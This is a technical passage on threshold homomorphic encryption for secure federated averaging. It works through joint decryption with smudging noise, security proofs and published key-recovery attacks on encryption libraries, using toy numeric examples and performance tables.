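Existing systems apply the weights of a weighted average at different points. In *FedML-HE*, the aggregator multiplies each ciphertext by its client's weight, which requires a homomorphic multiplication. In NVIDIA's federated-learning framework, FLARE, each client scales its own update before encrypting it. Jin and colleagues say this is why FLARE is faster than a version of FedML-HE built on the same encryption library. They object that the clients then learn something about how the server weights them, but this does not matter if the weights are public.

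### Decrypting the sum together

The aggregator sends the second part of the summed ciphertext, c_1, to every client. Client i multiplies it by its key share, adds smudging noise, and returns the decryption share

h_i = s_i·c_1 + e_smg,i

Adding all the decryption shares to c_0 gives

d = c_0 + h_1 + … + h_L = c_0 + s·c_1 + e_smg = Δm + e_ct + e_smg

where e_ct is the noise of the summed ciphertext and e_smg is the sum of the smudging noises. The products s_i·c_1 add up to s·c_1, so the clients have decrypted with s although none of them knows it. Decoding d then works as described earlier for BFV and CKKS, and needs no secret.

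In the example the smudging noises are 4, −3 and 2. The table shows what each client computes over the whole round:

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key share s_i (secret) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Published key value p_0,i | −370 | 371 | −372 | −371 |
| Input (secret) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Ciphertext part c_0 | −220 | 621 | −172 | 229 |
| Ciphertext part c_1 | 371 | −370 | 371 | 372 |
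| Smudging noise (secret) | 4 | −3 | 2 | 3 |
| Decryption share h_i | 376 | −375 | 374 | 375 |

The total is d = 229 + 375 = 604. Multiplying by t/q gives 604 × 20/1,000 = 12.08, which rounds to 12. The noise in d is 4, of which 1 comes from the ciphertexts and 3 from smudging. BFV decodes correctly as long as the noise stays below q/(2t) = 25. CKKS with the same scale would return 12.08, so the smudging noise would become part of the error in the average.

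Without smudging noise, the total would have been 601. Anyone who knows that the sum is 12 could then subtract 600 and obtain the exact ciphertext noise, which depends on the secret key. The smudging noise has to be far larger than the ciphertext noise to hide it, but the numbers in this example are too small to show that difference.

The protocol steps given by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues are misleading on this point. Each client draws its smudging noise from χ, the narrow distribution also used for encryption errors, but according to the security discussion that follows, the distribution must be much wider. A programmer who copied only the steps would get correct averages from an insecure protocol. Mouchet and colleagues draw the smudging noise from a separate distribution whose width depends on the noise in the ciphertext being decrypted, so the software has to track that noise.

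### What each party sends and sees

Only the clients' inputs, key shares and random choices need to stay secret in the protocol. The aggregator holds none of these, so anyone who recorded the traffic could repeat its work. An adversary that corrupts both the aggregator and client 2 therefore learns no more than client 2 would by tapping the network.

The size of the messages depends on the parameters. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues timed the protocol with 32 clients and updates of 16,384,000 parameters, using polynomials of n = 8,192 coefficients and a modulus of 120 bits. Each update then fills 2,000 ciphertexts. If software stores every coefficient in exactly 120 bits, each client's traffic with BFV is as follows:

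| Message | From and to | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Published key value p_0,i (once) | Client to everyone | 0.12 MB |
| Encrypted update (c_0, c_1) | Client to aggregator | 492 MB |
| Summed c_1 | Aggregator to client | 246 MB |
| Decryption share h_i | Client to aggregator | 246 MB |
| Decoded sum | Aggregator to client | 41 MB |

Each client uploads 737 MB per round, compared with 66 MB if it sent the same parameters unencrypted as 32-bit numbers. At 100 megabits per second, the encrypted upload takes about a minute.

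These amounts don't grow directly with the number of clients, though more clients need a somewhat larger modulus. The aggregator's incoming traffic does grow, reaching almost 24 GB per round for 32 clients. Mouchet and colleagues describe a way to spread this load. Because messages are always combined by addition, the clients can form a tree in which each one adds its children's messages to its own and sends the sum to its parent. The tree can also include helper machines that have no input and no key share.

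Clients can go offline while the aggregator adds the ciphertexts, but they must return for decryption. If client 3 does not return in the example, the total is 229 + 376 − 375 = 230, which decodes to 5 instead of 12.

### What the aggregator and one client can compute

If the aggregator colludes with client 2, together they have all the messages and client 2's input 5, key share −1 and random choices. From the sum they can work out that the other two inputs total 7, which the definition of input privacy allows.

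To find out client 1's input, they would have to decrypt the ciphertext (−220, 371), which means computing c_0 + s·c_1. They can add the part that depends on client 2's key share:

−220 + (−1)·371 = −591

This equals 409 modulo 1,000 and decodes to 8, but client 1's value is 3. The same attempt on client 3's ciphertext gives 457, which decodes to 9 instead of 4. Both results lack the contribution of the honest clients' key shares, (s_1 + s_3)·371 = 742. Removing client 2's part turns client 1's ciphertext into (409, 371), an encryption of 3 under the key s_1 + s_3, and nobody in the coalition has that key.

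If all the clients had held the same key, client 2 would have known s = 1. It could then have computed −220 + 371 = 151, which decodes to 3, and −172 + 371 = 199, which decodes to 4.

A larger coalition can remove more key shares, but at least one share remains as long as one client is honest. If clients 2 and 3 both collude with the aggregator, client 1's ciphertext is still encrypted under s_1, the same kind of secret that protects an ordinary RLWE ciphertext. The coalition does learn client 1's input, 3, but only by subtracting the inputs of clients 2 and 3, 5 and 4, from the sum, 12.

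The coalition also sees the honest clients' decryption shares. Each share is a known polynomial multiplied by a secret key share, plus noise, so under the RLWE assumption it looks random, as the published key values do. The shares for the sum don't decrypt any individual ciphertext, because each client multiplied its key share by the c_1 of the sum. An individual ciphertext has a different c_1, so these shares don't cancel its mask.

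The integers are too small to show these last two protections:

- A key share has only three possible values. Client 1's decryption share, 376, is so close to 372 that its key share must be 1.
- The collective public key gives away s in the same way, because p_0 is exactly −p_1.
- Client 1's own c_1 is 371, almost the same as the sum's 372, so the decryption shares for the sum happen to work on it as well: −220 + 375 = 155, which decodes to 3.
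- Client 1's key share equals s by coincidence, so if it were the colluding client, it could decrypt everything with its own share.

With n = 8,192, a key share has 3⁸¹⁹² possible values, and each coefficient of s_i·c_1 depends on all the coefficients of s_i.

One difficulty remains even at full size, because the decryption shares are not independent random-looking values. Together with c_0, they must add up to a total that decodes to the average. The coalition knows c_0, the average and its own shares, so it knows in advance roughly what the honest clients' shares add up to. A security proof has to show that this relation reveals nothing beyond the average.

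### Keeping the average from the aggregator

If the clients send all their decryption shares to the aggregator, the aggregator learns the average. The simplest way to prevent this is for one client to withhold its share. Mouchet and colleagues use this method in a protocol where one party retrieves a record from a database spread over the others.

In the example, clients 2 and 3 send their shares and client 1 does not. The aggregator gets 229 − 375 + 374 = 228, which decodes to 5. It passes 228 to client 1, which adds s_1·c_1 = 372 and gets 600, which decodes to 12. Client 1 needs no smudging noise for this step because it does not publish the product. With real parameters, the aggregator's pair, here (228, 372), is an encryption of the sum under client 1's key share. Client 1 then has to send the result to the other clients over a channel that the aggregator cannot read.

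The clients can also re-encrypt the sum for a receiver who has a public key (p_0′, p_1′). In place of h_i, client i sends two polynomials:

s_i·c_1 + u_i·p_0′ + e_0,i  and  u_i·p_1′ + e_1,i

Here u_i is a fresh random polynomial with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, e_0,i is smudging noise and e_1,i is an ordinary small error. The first polynomial removes client i's share of the old mask and adds part of a new one. The aggregator adds the first polynomials to c_0 and sums the second polynomials to obtain a ciphertext that only the receiver can open. In the earlier example of ten hospitals computing a statistic for a health ministry, the ministry would publish a key and later decrypt one ciphertext, without needing a private channel to any hospital. But each hospital would send twice as much data at this stage as in ordinary joint decryption.

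A federation could use the same procedure to send the average to all its clients, with a receiver key that every client has and the aggregator lacks. Sharing this key does not bring back the original failure, because clients never encrypt individual updates under it.

### Running time

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues ran the protocol on one thread of a server processor, with the parameters given above and about 20 bits of precision. The totals include one client's encryption and its part in decryption, plus the aggregation, but not network transfers.

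| Step | BFV | CKKS |
|---|---|---|
| Key setup, once (client) | 2.2 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Encryption (client) | 6.5 s | 12.6 s |
| Addition (aggregator) | 2.4 s | 3.1 s |
| Joint decryption (client) | 28.8 s | 37.3 s |
| Total per round | 37.7 s | 53.0 s |

Joint decryption takes about three quarters of the time with BFV and 70% with CKKS, mainly because drawing and adding very wide smudging noise is slow. Homomorphic addition is the fastest step of the round. The aggregator's work grows in proportion to the number of clients, but if the parameters stay the same, each client takes the same time to encrypt its update and compute its decryption share regardless of the number of clients.

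A minute of computation is tolerable for an institution that trains for several minutes or hours between rounds. These measurements used randomly generated updates, so they show the overhead of the cryptography but not how a complete training run between institutions would perform.

### Software and use in federated learning

Two open-source libraries, Lattigo and OpenFHE, implement the method. Mouchet and colleagues released their protocol as part of Lattigo, which is written in Go and covers both BFV and CKKS. *PANTHERIA*, by Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues, summarises the threshold versions of BFV, CKKS and a related scheme, BGV, in both libraries. The team, which includes Mouchet and two of the researchers behind the 2012 construction, wrote it for NIST, which has invited submissions of threshold schemes. At a NIST workshop in January 2026, Polyakov, Peikert and Liu (2026) presented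 the submission, also under the title *PANTHERIA*, and described how both libraries generate keys by homomorphic addition, the method used in the example.

A library provides the separate steps, but a federation also needs software that exchanges the messages in the right order. *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Mouchet, 2023) describes Helium, a system built on Lattigo that does this. The parties hand most of the work to one semi-honest helper, such as a cloud server, which resembles the aggregator in federated learning. The helper has no key share, so the system can tolerate it colluding with some of the parties. Earlier systems that offloaded this much work relied on several non-colluding servers.

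Froelicher and others were among the first to apply the method to machine learning, using the CKKS version from Lattigo to train models and make predictions. Other developers have since added OpenFHE's threshold CKKS to federated averaging for use in healthcare and finance.

General-purpose frameworks were slower to adopt threshold keys. When Jin and colleagues compared their system, *FedML-HE*, with FLARE and IBM's federated-learning library, neither of those two had threshold keys, though both offered homomorphic encryption. *FedML-HE* supports threshold keys through PALISADE, the predecessor of OpenFHE, but the researchers tested this option with only two parties and kept the shared key as the default. Anyone assessing a system that advertises homomorphic encryption therefore needs to know who holds the secret key, since the same encryption scheme may be used with shared or threshold keys.

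Input privacy also depends on which parameters the clients encrypt. In tests by Jin and colleagues, full encryption increased an update for the image model ResNet-50 from 98 MB to 1.58 GB. To save bandwidth, their system encrypts only the parameters it estimates to be most revealing, for instance the top 10%, and sends the rest in the clear. This stopped a known reconstruction attack on images in their experiments. But the aggregator sees the exact values of the unencrypted parameters, so the system does not provide input privacy as defined above, even with threshold keys.

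## Proving that the coalition learns only the average

Proving input privacy for the threshold protocol requires a simulator whose invented decryption shares combine to give the known average. *Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE* (Asharov, Jain and colleagues, 2012) gives such a simulator for a threshold scheme that supports arbitrary computations on encrypted data, and Mouchet and colleagues adapted the argument to RLWE. Averaging needs only additions, so the proof is short enough to check by hand.

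Let m_i be the polynomial that client i encrypts after weighting and rounding, and let m* be the sum of all the m_i. The trusted party in the ideal execution returns m*. Rounding must come before the sum because 0.4 + 0.4 rounds to 1, while rounding each 0.4 first gives a sum of 0. A simulator that knew only the exact average could therefore get the last digit wrong.

The proof singles out one honest client, h. If several clients are honest, any of them will do.

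### What the simulator does

The simulator runs the whole protocol by itself. It knows the coalition's inputs, key shares and random choices, and it knows m*.

1. **Keys.** For each honest client it draws a key share and computes the published key value as the protocol prescribes. These are invented keys, since it does not know the real ones.
2. **Ciphertexts.** It encrypts zero for every honest client. For the corrupted clients it encrypts their true inputs with their own random choices.
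3. **Decryption shares.** For every client except h it follows the protocol. For client h it works backwards from the known result:

h̃_h = Δm* + e_smg,h − c_0 − c_1·(sum of s_i over all i ≠ h)

Here (c_0, c_1) is the summed ciphertext and e_smg,h is fresh smudging noise. Adding the other clients' shares and c_0 to h̃_h leaves only Δm* and the smudging noise, so the total decodes to the correct result, m*.

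In the earlier example, the inputs were 3, 5 and 4, with q = 1,000, Δ = 50 and p_1 = 371. Suppose that the aggregator and client 2 collude. The simulator receives client 2's input 5, its random choices and the sum 12, and takes client 1 as h. One possible run is this:

| | Client 1 (simulated) | Client 2 (corrupted) | Client 3 (simulated) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key share | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
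| Published key value | −371 | 371 | 372 | 372 |
| Encrypted value | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ciphertext part c_0 | 373 | −122 | 372 | 623 |
| Ciphertext part c_1 | 371 | −370 | 370 | 371 |
| Smudging noise | 4 | −3 | 2 | 3 |
| Decryption share | 723 | −374 | −369 | −20 |

The ciphertexts contain 0, 5 and 0, so a genuine decryption would return 5, and client 1's genuine share would be 371 + 4 = 375. The simulator instead computes this share as 600 + 4 − 623 + 2·371 = 723. The total is then 623 − 20 = 603, which decodes to 12.

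The fake share is easy to spot only because the integers are so small. With full-size integers, the coalition would need to know s_h to recognise it.

### Where the backwards share goes wrong without extra noise

The real share of client h can be written in the same form as the simulated one. Decrypting the sum with the full key gives c_0 + s·c_1 = Δm* + e_ct. Solving for the part that belongs to client h and adding its smudging noise gives

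h_h = Δm* + e_ct + e_smg,h − c_0 − c_1·(sum of s_i over all i ≠ h)

The two formulas differ only by the ciphertext noise, e_ct. In the original run, client 1 sent 376. For the same ciphertexts, the simulator's formula gives 600 + 4 − 229 = 375, and the difference of 1 is e_ct.

The simulator cannot make up this difference by guessing. The ciphertext noise is e_ct = u·e_pk + e_0 + s·e_1, where u, e_0 and e_1 are now the sums of the clients' encryption randomness. The noise therefore depends on the secret key and the honest clients' private randomness, and it must be consistent with the keys and ciphertexts that the coalition already holds.

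If client h added no smudging noise, its decryption share would be exactly s_h·c_1, and the coalition could solve the resulting n linear equations for s_h. It could check the solution by computing p_0,h + p_1·s_h, which is small for the true key share because it equals the key error. A solution computed from a simulated decryption share would fail this check. The coalition could therefore tell the real view from the simulated one, and in the real view it would also learn client h's key share.

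BFV has the same problem as CKKS. Its rounding removes the noise from the decoded average, but the coalition sees the shares before rounding.

### The smudging lemma

The remedy is to draw e_smg,h from a range so wide that adding e_ct does not noticeably change its distribution. Asharov and colleagues state this as a lemma and credit Bendlin and Damgård with the idea of using it in decryption. Let e be a fixed integer between −B_ct and B_ct, and draw r uniformly from the integers between −B_smg and B_smg. Then r and r + e are statistically indistinguishable if B_ct/B_smg is negligible.

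The proof is a counting argument. If B_smg = 10 and e = 3, then r takes each of the 21 values from −10 to 10 with probability 1/21, and r + e takes each of the 21 values from −7 to 13 with the same probability. The two distributions agree on the 18 values from −7 to 10. Only r can be −10, −9 or −8, and only r + e can be 11, 12 or 13.

The statistical distance between two distributions is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities. Here it is ½ · 6/21 = 1/7. In general it is

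|e| / (2·B_smg + 1) ≤ B_ct / (2·B_smg + 1)

or about half of B_ct/B_smg at most. No test can tell the distributions apart with a greater advantage than this distance, however much computing power it uses.

This bound applies to one coefficient. Client h draws its noise independently for each coefficient, so the total distance for N decrypted coefficients is at most N·B_ct/(2·B_smg + 1). Morona-Mínguez and colleagues set B_smg to 2^(λ/2)·B_ct, which is 2⁶⁴ times B_ct when λ = 128. With uniform noise of that width, the distance is at most 2⁻⁶⁵ per coefficient. For an update of 16,384,000 parameters, the total is at most about 2⁻⁴¹ per round, and about 2⁻³¹, or one in two billion, over 1,000 rounds of training.

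That is far from the 2⁻¹²⁸ that a reader might expect from λ = 128. Mouchet and colleagues use Gaussian noise with 2^λ times the variance of the ciphertext noise, and they argue from the ratio of the variances, which is 2⁻¹²⁸. This ratio describes how much the ciphertext noise widens the distribution if one looks at the noise alone. But the coalition also has the keys and ciphertexts, which determine e_ct even though computing it is infeasible. A statistical argument therefore has to treat e_ct as a fixed shift, as the lemma does. For Gaussian noise, a fixed shift e produces a distance of about 0.4·|e|/σ_smg, where σ_smg is the standard deviation of the smudging noise. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the distance is again around 2⁻⁶⁴ per coefficient.

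Smudging also lets the simulator leave out the CKKS error e_ct. The real decoded result contains (e_ct + e_smg)/Δ and the simulated one contains only e_smg/Δ, but by the lemma the two are indistinguishable. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues' proof for individual keys has the same outline, except that the clients cancel e_ct instead of hiding it with smudging noise.

### From the real view to the simulated one

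To show that the coalition cannot tell the simulated view from the real one, the proof changes the real view into the simulated one in small steps. If the coalition cannot detect any single step, it cannot detect the total change. Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument because the intermediate views are known as hybrids.

1. **Compute client h's decryption share backwards.** By the smudging lemma, this changes the view by a statistical distance of at most N·B_ct/(2·B_smg + 1). Nothing in the view now depends on s_h except the published key value p_0,h = −p_1·s_h + e_h.
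2. **Replace p_0,h with a uniformly random polynomial.** The pair (p_0,h, p_1) is an RLWE sample with secret s_h, so the coalition cannot notice. The collective key p_0 is p_0,h plus the other clients' values, which they drew independently of it. A uniform polynomial plus an independent one is uniform, so a single honest key share is enough to make p_0 random.
3. **Replace the honest clients' updates with zeros.** An honest ciphertext is (Δm + u·p_0 + e_0, u·p_1 + e_1). Since p_0 and p_1 are both random, u·p_0 + e_0 and u·p_1 + e_1 are two RLWE samples with the secret u, and both look uniform. Adding Δm to something uniform leaves it uniform, so an encryption of m looks the same as an encryption of zero.
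4. **Put a genuine key value back.** Replacing the random p_0,h with −p_1·s_h + e_h for a freshly drawn s_h is step 2 in reverse. The result is the simulator's output.

The RLWE assumption protects s_h only if the coalition sees nothing else computed from s_h. Client h's real decryption share is computed from s_h, so the proof has to deal with decryption first, even though the simulator handles it last.

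Let ε be the best advantage that any feasible algorithm has in distinguishing one or two RLWE samples with the same secret from random polynomials, and let K be the number of honest ciphertexts. Step 3 costs at most 2ε per ciphertext, because the proof first replaces the ciphertext with random polynomials and then replaces those with an encryption of zero. The coalition's total advantage is therefore at most

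2(K + 1)·ε + N·B_ct/(2·B_smg + 1)

The first term depends on the hardness of RLWE, while the second is purely statistical. Mouchet's 2023 thesis also separates them in its security theorem, where the simulated messages are computationally indistinguishable from the real ones and the decrypted output is statistically close to the ideal one. A designer has to make both terms small, because wider smudging noise does not make up for RLWE parameters that are easy to break, nor does a harder RLWE instance hide ciphertext noise that the smudging fails to cover.

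If the clients keep their keys for many rounds, K and N are the total numbers of ciphertexts and coefficients across all rounds. The simulator receives m* for each round in turn. With CKKS, the honest clients train their next updates from a noisy average, so the noise in one round affects the inputs of the next. A proof for several rounds should therefore have the trusted party add the smudging noise itself and give everyone the same noisy result.

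### A single honest client and a corrupted aggregator

If client h is the only honest client, the simulator can compute its input by subtracting the coalition's inputs from m*, so it does not need to encrypt zeros. Mouchet notes that the simulator for each part of the protocol then reproduces the real transcript. A completed round would satisfy the definition even if client h sent its update unencrypted.

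The encryption still protects client h if a round stops before decryption. The coalition then has h's ciphertext but no average to subtract its own updates from. Steps 2 to 4 show that the ciphertext looks like an encryption of zero, even when only one client is honest.

The proof stays the same if the adversary corrupts the aggregator. Mouchet and colleagues assume that the adversary sees every message in the protocol, so their simulator already produces everything the aggregator receives.

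The proof also covers the variant in which one client withholds its decryption share to keep the aggregator from learning the average. If the aggregator colludes with nobody, h can be the withholding client. Its share never enters the view, so it doesn't need to be computed backwards, and the proof relies only on RLWE.

With CKKS, however, the withholding client can leak its key share when it passes the result on. In the earlier example, client 1 received 228 from the aggregator, added s_1·c_1 = 372 without smudging noise, and got 600. With BFV it would send the other clients the rounded sum, 12, which contains no noise as long as the rounding never fails. With CKKS it would send 600/50 = 12.00 at full precision. If client 2 colludes with the aggregator, they can multiply by 50, subtract 228 and obtain exactly 372. Since c_1 is also 372, they learn that client 1's key share is 1. At full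 size they would recover the share by solving linear equations. In the CKKS version, client 1 must therefore add smudging noise before it sends out the average.

### Decrypting the same ciphertext twice

Clients may have to repeat a decryption, for instance because the connection failed after some of them had sent their shares. Suppose that client h answers both requests with fresh noise. Its two shares are then

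s_h·c_1 + e_smg,h and s_h·c_1 + e′_smg,h

If the same ciphertext is decrypted twice, the simulator can use the backwards formula twice, with fresh noise each time. Both simulated shares omit the ciphertext noise e_ct, so the statistical distance at most doubles, and after T decryptions it is at most T times as large. A coalition could also average the shares, but averaging T of them reduces the standard deviation of Gaussian smudging noise only by a factor of √T. If the smudging noise is 2⁶⁴ times as wide as the ciphertext noise, the coalition would need about 2¹²⁸ shares to bring the two to the same size. If the smudging noise is narrow, a few shares would be enough.

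The proof by Mouchet and colleagues does not cover decrypting the same ciphertext more than once. Their simulator draws the shares of all honest clients except h uniformly at random, then chooses h's share so that the total is right. In a second decryption it would draw new, unrelated random polynomials. A client's real shares of the same ciphertext differ only by the difference of two noise terms, which is small compared with q, so the coalition could tell the simulation from a real run. A corrected simulator would draw one random polynomial per honest client and add fresh noise to it for each decryption.

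Their proof also requires the ciphertext's noise to include a fresh part that comes from an honest client and is unknown to the adversary. Otherwise the adversary might estimate the smudging noise from the output and remove it from the shares. Federated averaging meets this condition in an ordinary round because every honest client encrypts a new update. The simulator described above does not need the condition, because it computes the other honest clients' shares from invented keys and does not rely on a share looking random by itself.

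A client can avoid the question by storing its share and resending it, since the coalition learns nothing new from a second copy.

### Corrupted clients who choose their randomness badly

Step 2 assumed that the corrupted clients draw their keys independently of p_0,h. Asharov and colleagues drop this assumption and prove security against a semi-malicious adversary, which can pick its keys after seeing the honest parties' key values.

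Some bad choices are harmless. If client 2 sets its own smudging noise to zero, the proof still works, because it uses only the noise of client h. A badly chosen key is harder to deal with. Write p′ = −p_1·s′ + e′ for the sum of the key values of all clients except h. If the corrupted clients choose theirs after seeing p_0,h, the collective key p_0 = p_0,h + p′ need not be random, even when p_0,h is. Rearranging an honest client's ciphertext shows what remains of the protection:

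c_0 = (Δm + u·p_0,h + e_0) − s′·c_1 + (s′·e_1 + u·e′)

The first bracket, together with c_1, is an encryption under client h's own public key, which the corrupted clients did not influence. Anyone who knows s′ can compute the term s′·c_1. The remainder, s′·e_1 + u·e′, is small but depends on both the encryption randomness and the adversary's choices. The client can hide it by sampling e_0 from a much wider distribution than usual, so that the smudging lemma applies again.

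Asharov and colleagues prove this for the version of the scheme based on ordinary learning with errors, using a game in which the attacker sees an honest party's public key and then picks its own. They add smudging noise to the keys for multiplying ciphertexts, to each encryption, and to decryption. Computing an average does not require the multiplication keys, so a federation that needs this stronger guarantee has to add smudging noise to the encryptions as well as to the decryption shares.

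With that noise in place, a faulty random number generator at one hospital does not endanger the other hospitals' updates. The proof does not cover that hospital's own update, because every step requires the honest client's key share, encryption randomness and smudging noise to be properly random.

In the game, the attacker must know a secret s′ and a small error e′ that explain the key it publishes. Without this requirement the protocol fails completely. A malicious client 2 could wait for the other key values and publish

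p_0,2 = (−p_1·s′ + e′) − (sum of p_0,i over all i ≠ 2)

The collective key would then be −p_1·s′ + e′, an ordinary public key whose secret client 2 knows, so client 2 could decrypt every update by itself. If it sent its decryption share last, it could also make the total correct, and the other clients would not notice.

To rule this out, Asharov and colleagues have each party give a zero-knowledge proof that its messages fit some valid choice of random values. The proof reveals nothing about those values. The parties do not have to prove that they chose the values at random, because the protocol is secure even when corrupted parties choose them badly. This avoids the two extra rounds of communication that the parties would otherwise need to generate their randomness jointly.

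## How decrypted results can expose the secret key

Without smudging noise, the threshold protocol loses its security proof and can also expose the secret key. A coalition that sees a ciphertext together with its exact decryption can often compute the key, and IND-CPA security does not rule this out.

### One CKKS decryption gives away the key

The toy ciphertext used earlier to explain RLWE has b = −423 + 102x and a = 200 + 417x, with q = 1,024 and Δ = 64. CKKS decrypts it to 3.03125 and 4.984375. Anyone who sees these numbers can multiply them by 64 to get 194 + 319x, which is exactly b + a·s. Subtracting b leaves a·s = 617 + 217x. If the unknown key is s_0 + s_1·x, this amounts to two equations modulo 1,024:

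200·s_0 − 417·s_1 = 617
417·s_0 + 200·s_1 = 217

The only solution is s_0 = 1 and s_1 = −1, so the key is 1 − x. With BFV, decryption would return 3 and 5, and the same steps would give 146 + 265x, which is not the key. Rounding removes the noise from the decrypted message but not from the equations, so solving them gives the wrong result.

The attack does not use the message. *HE-OFT* (2026), which describes a federated fine-tuning system, notes that an adversary can therefore mount it without predicting the result of the computation. In an averaging round, anyone who holds the summed ciphertext (c_0, c_1) and the full-precision CKKS total d can compute s·c_1 = d − c_0 and solve for the secret key s. One ciphertext gives n equations in n unknowns. If they have more than one solution, another ciphertext from the same update will usually determine s.

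Li and Micciancio published this attack in 2021. They also showed that it worked on most mainstream libraries that offered CKKS, according to *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes* (Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, 2024).

### The IND-CPA-D game

Li and Micciancio also proposed a stronger definition of security, IND-CPA-D, in which the D stands for decryption. It is a game between an adversary and a challenger who holds the keys:

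1. The challenger generates the keys, secretly tosses a coin and starts an empty list.
2. The adversary may submit a pair of messages. The challenger encrypts the left or the right one, depending on the coin, returns the ciphertext and adds the pair and the ciphertext to the list.
3. The adversary may choose a function and some entries in the list. The challenger applies the function to the left messages, to the right messages and to the ciphertexts, and adds the three results as a new entry.
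4. The adversary may ask for the decryption of an entry. The challenger agrees only if the left and right messages of that entry are equal.
5. After as many requests as it likes, the adversary guesses the coin.

In step 4, the challenger returns the decryption algorithm's output. The adversary chose the messages and the function, so it already knows what the decryption should be, and any difference between the output and that expected message is new information. For CKKS, the difference is the ciphertext noise. The adversary can submit a pair of identical messages, ask for the decryption, use the noise to solve for the key, and decrypt every other ciphertext.

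The adversary cannot submit ciphertexts that it has made up or altered. The game therefore models someone who encrypts honestly and sees honestly computed results, so it is a natural test for averaging protocols.

### Exact schemes leak through decryption failures

Until 2024 most cryptographers believed that decrypted results could not expose the secret key of an exact scheme. Li and Micciancio had proved that an exact scheme with IND-CPA security also has IND-CPA-D security, but their proof assumes that decryption almost never fails. Cheon, Choe and colleagues point out in *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (2024) that nearly all competitive implementations estimate their failure probability heuristically. An adversary who chooses the additions can make failures far more likely than estimated.

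In BFV with q = 1,024 and t = 16, a coefficient decodes correctly as long as its noise stays below 32. If an encryption of zero has noise 3 in one coefficient, the sum of ten copies has noise 30 there and decodes to 0, while the sum of eleven copies has noise 33 and decodes to 1. The original noise is therefore between 32/11 and 32/10, and the only whole number in that range is 3. The challenger cannot refuse any of these decryptions, because every multiple of zero is zero.

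Checri and colleagues find the point where decryption starts to fail by doubling the ciphertext until it no longer decrypts correctly, then searching between the last two multiples. This gives the size of the noise but not always its sign. To check whether the noise in two ciphertexts has the same sign, they scale both until the noise is close to the limit and add them. If the sum fails to decrypt correctly, the signs agree. Once they have n ciphertexts whose noise has the same sign, they solve the equations for the secret key twice, once assuming positive noise and once assuming negative noise, and test which solution decrypts correctly.

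The attack was run on several encryption libraries. BGV is an exact RLWE scheme. TFHElib implements TFHE, which is also exact but has much smaller ciphertexts.

| Target | n | Bits in q | Ciphertexts | Decryptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, BFV | 4,096 | 58 | 7,393 | 664,138 | 1 min 20 s |
| OpenFHE, BFV | 16,384 | 120 | 32,700 | 6,630,736 | 75 min 30 s |
| OpenFHE, BGV | 16,384 | 71 | 32,779 | 3,475,514 | 68 min 50 s |
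| Lattigo, BFV | 4,096 | 101 | 9,814 | 1,071,497 | 6 min 40 s |
| Lattigo, threshold BFV with 5 parties | 4,096 | 101 | 11,595 | 1,137,984 | 18 min 20 s |
| TFHElib | 1,024 | 32 | 5,608 | 223,098 | 0.4 s |

HElib was the only library that resisted. It keeps a running estimate of the noise in each ciphertext and does not decrypt when the estimate is too high, so the attacker never sees a decryption failure. Checri and colleagues add that an attacker might still be able to narrow down the noise.

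Cheon and colleagues' attack needs far fewer decryptions. If the attacker doubles the toy ciphertext six times, its noise becomes 64 × 3 = 192, which decodes to 3. The noise is now in the message's position, so a single decryption reveals it, including its sign. They ran the attack on OpenFHE's BFV with n = 4,096 and a 60-bit q, doubling an encryption of zero 44 times.

OpenFHE allowed the decryption because it estimates noise as if the ciphertexts in a sum were independent. Independent noise partly cancels, so 44 successive additions would make the noise only about 2²² times as wide. But adding a ciphertext to itself doubles the noise each time, so the noise actually became 2⁴⁴ times as wide.

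They also attacked TFHE-rs, another TFHE library. Its default settings allow about one failure in 2⁴⁰ operations, and one failure would take about 300 years to occur on one processor thread, so they simulated the failures and recovered the whole key from fewer than 256 of them. They also attacked the real library with settings that made about 1% of operations fail, and recovered 597 of the 600 key coefficients from a million attempts.

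For a scheme with IND-CPA security, decryptions increase an attacker's advantage by at most the number of decryptions times the probability that a decryption fails. A federation that decrypts 2,000 ciphertexts in each of 1,000 rounds makes about 2²¹ decryptions. With a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, the bound is 2⁻¹⁹, or about one in 500,000. Cheon and colleagues found a failure probability of 2⁻¹⁷ in one TFHE compiler, which makes the bound greater than 1 and therefore too weak to limit the advantage.

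### Threshold decryption with too little noise

IND-CPA-D matters more for threshold schemes because their clients routinely receive decryptions. Cheon and colleagues prove that any IND-CPA-D attack on the scheme underlying a threshold scheme yields an equally successful attack on the threshold scheme. The attacker doesn't need to corrupt any clients, because it can combine their decryption shares and run the original attack. "Decryption" in this theorem includes any noise the clients add to their shares, so the theorem does not show that a threshold scheme with enough smudging is insecure.

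In the five-party experiment with Lattigo, each party added smudging noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, the default in version 5. The attack still recovered the key. It took almost three times as long as it did against the single-key version, partly because joint decryption is slower, but it needed only 6% more decryptions. Lattigo versions up to 4 let users turn the noise off.

Some of Lattigo's example settings use 2³⁰ instead. That hides the noise of a fresh ciphertext, but the attacker can still look for coefficients whose noise is exactly zero. If the attacker doubles a ciphertext many times, any nonzero noise grows until decryption fails, while zero noise stays zero. The smudging noise does not grow, because the clients add it only once, at decryption. A coefficient that still decodes to 0 after enough doublings must have had zero noise, and it gives an exact equation for the key.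 Checri and colleagues found 13 such ciphertexts among 600 by checking a single coefficient. The attack needs about 50 times as many ciphertexts as before, which they still consider practical. To prevent it, the clients must add smudging noise that grows with the noise of the ciphertext they are decrypting.

All these attacks depend on ciphertexts that nobody would create in an honest averaging round, but a semi-honest coalition can succeed without them if the smudging noise is as narrow as 3.2. Suppose two clients use BFV with n = 8,192 and client 2 colludes with the aggregator. After decryption, they can subtract the average from the total d to get e_ct + e_smg. The ciphertext noise e_ct is u·e_pk + e_0 + s·e_1, where u, e_0 and e_1 are sums over both clients, and client 2 knows its own part of each. Every coefficient therefore gives a linear equation in the unknown coefficients of s and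 e_pk, with client 1's part acting as random error.

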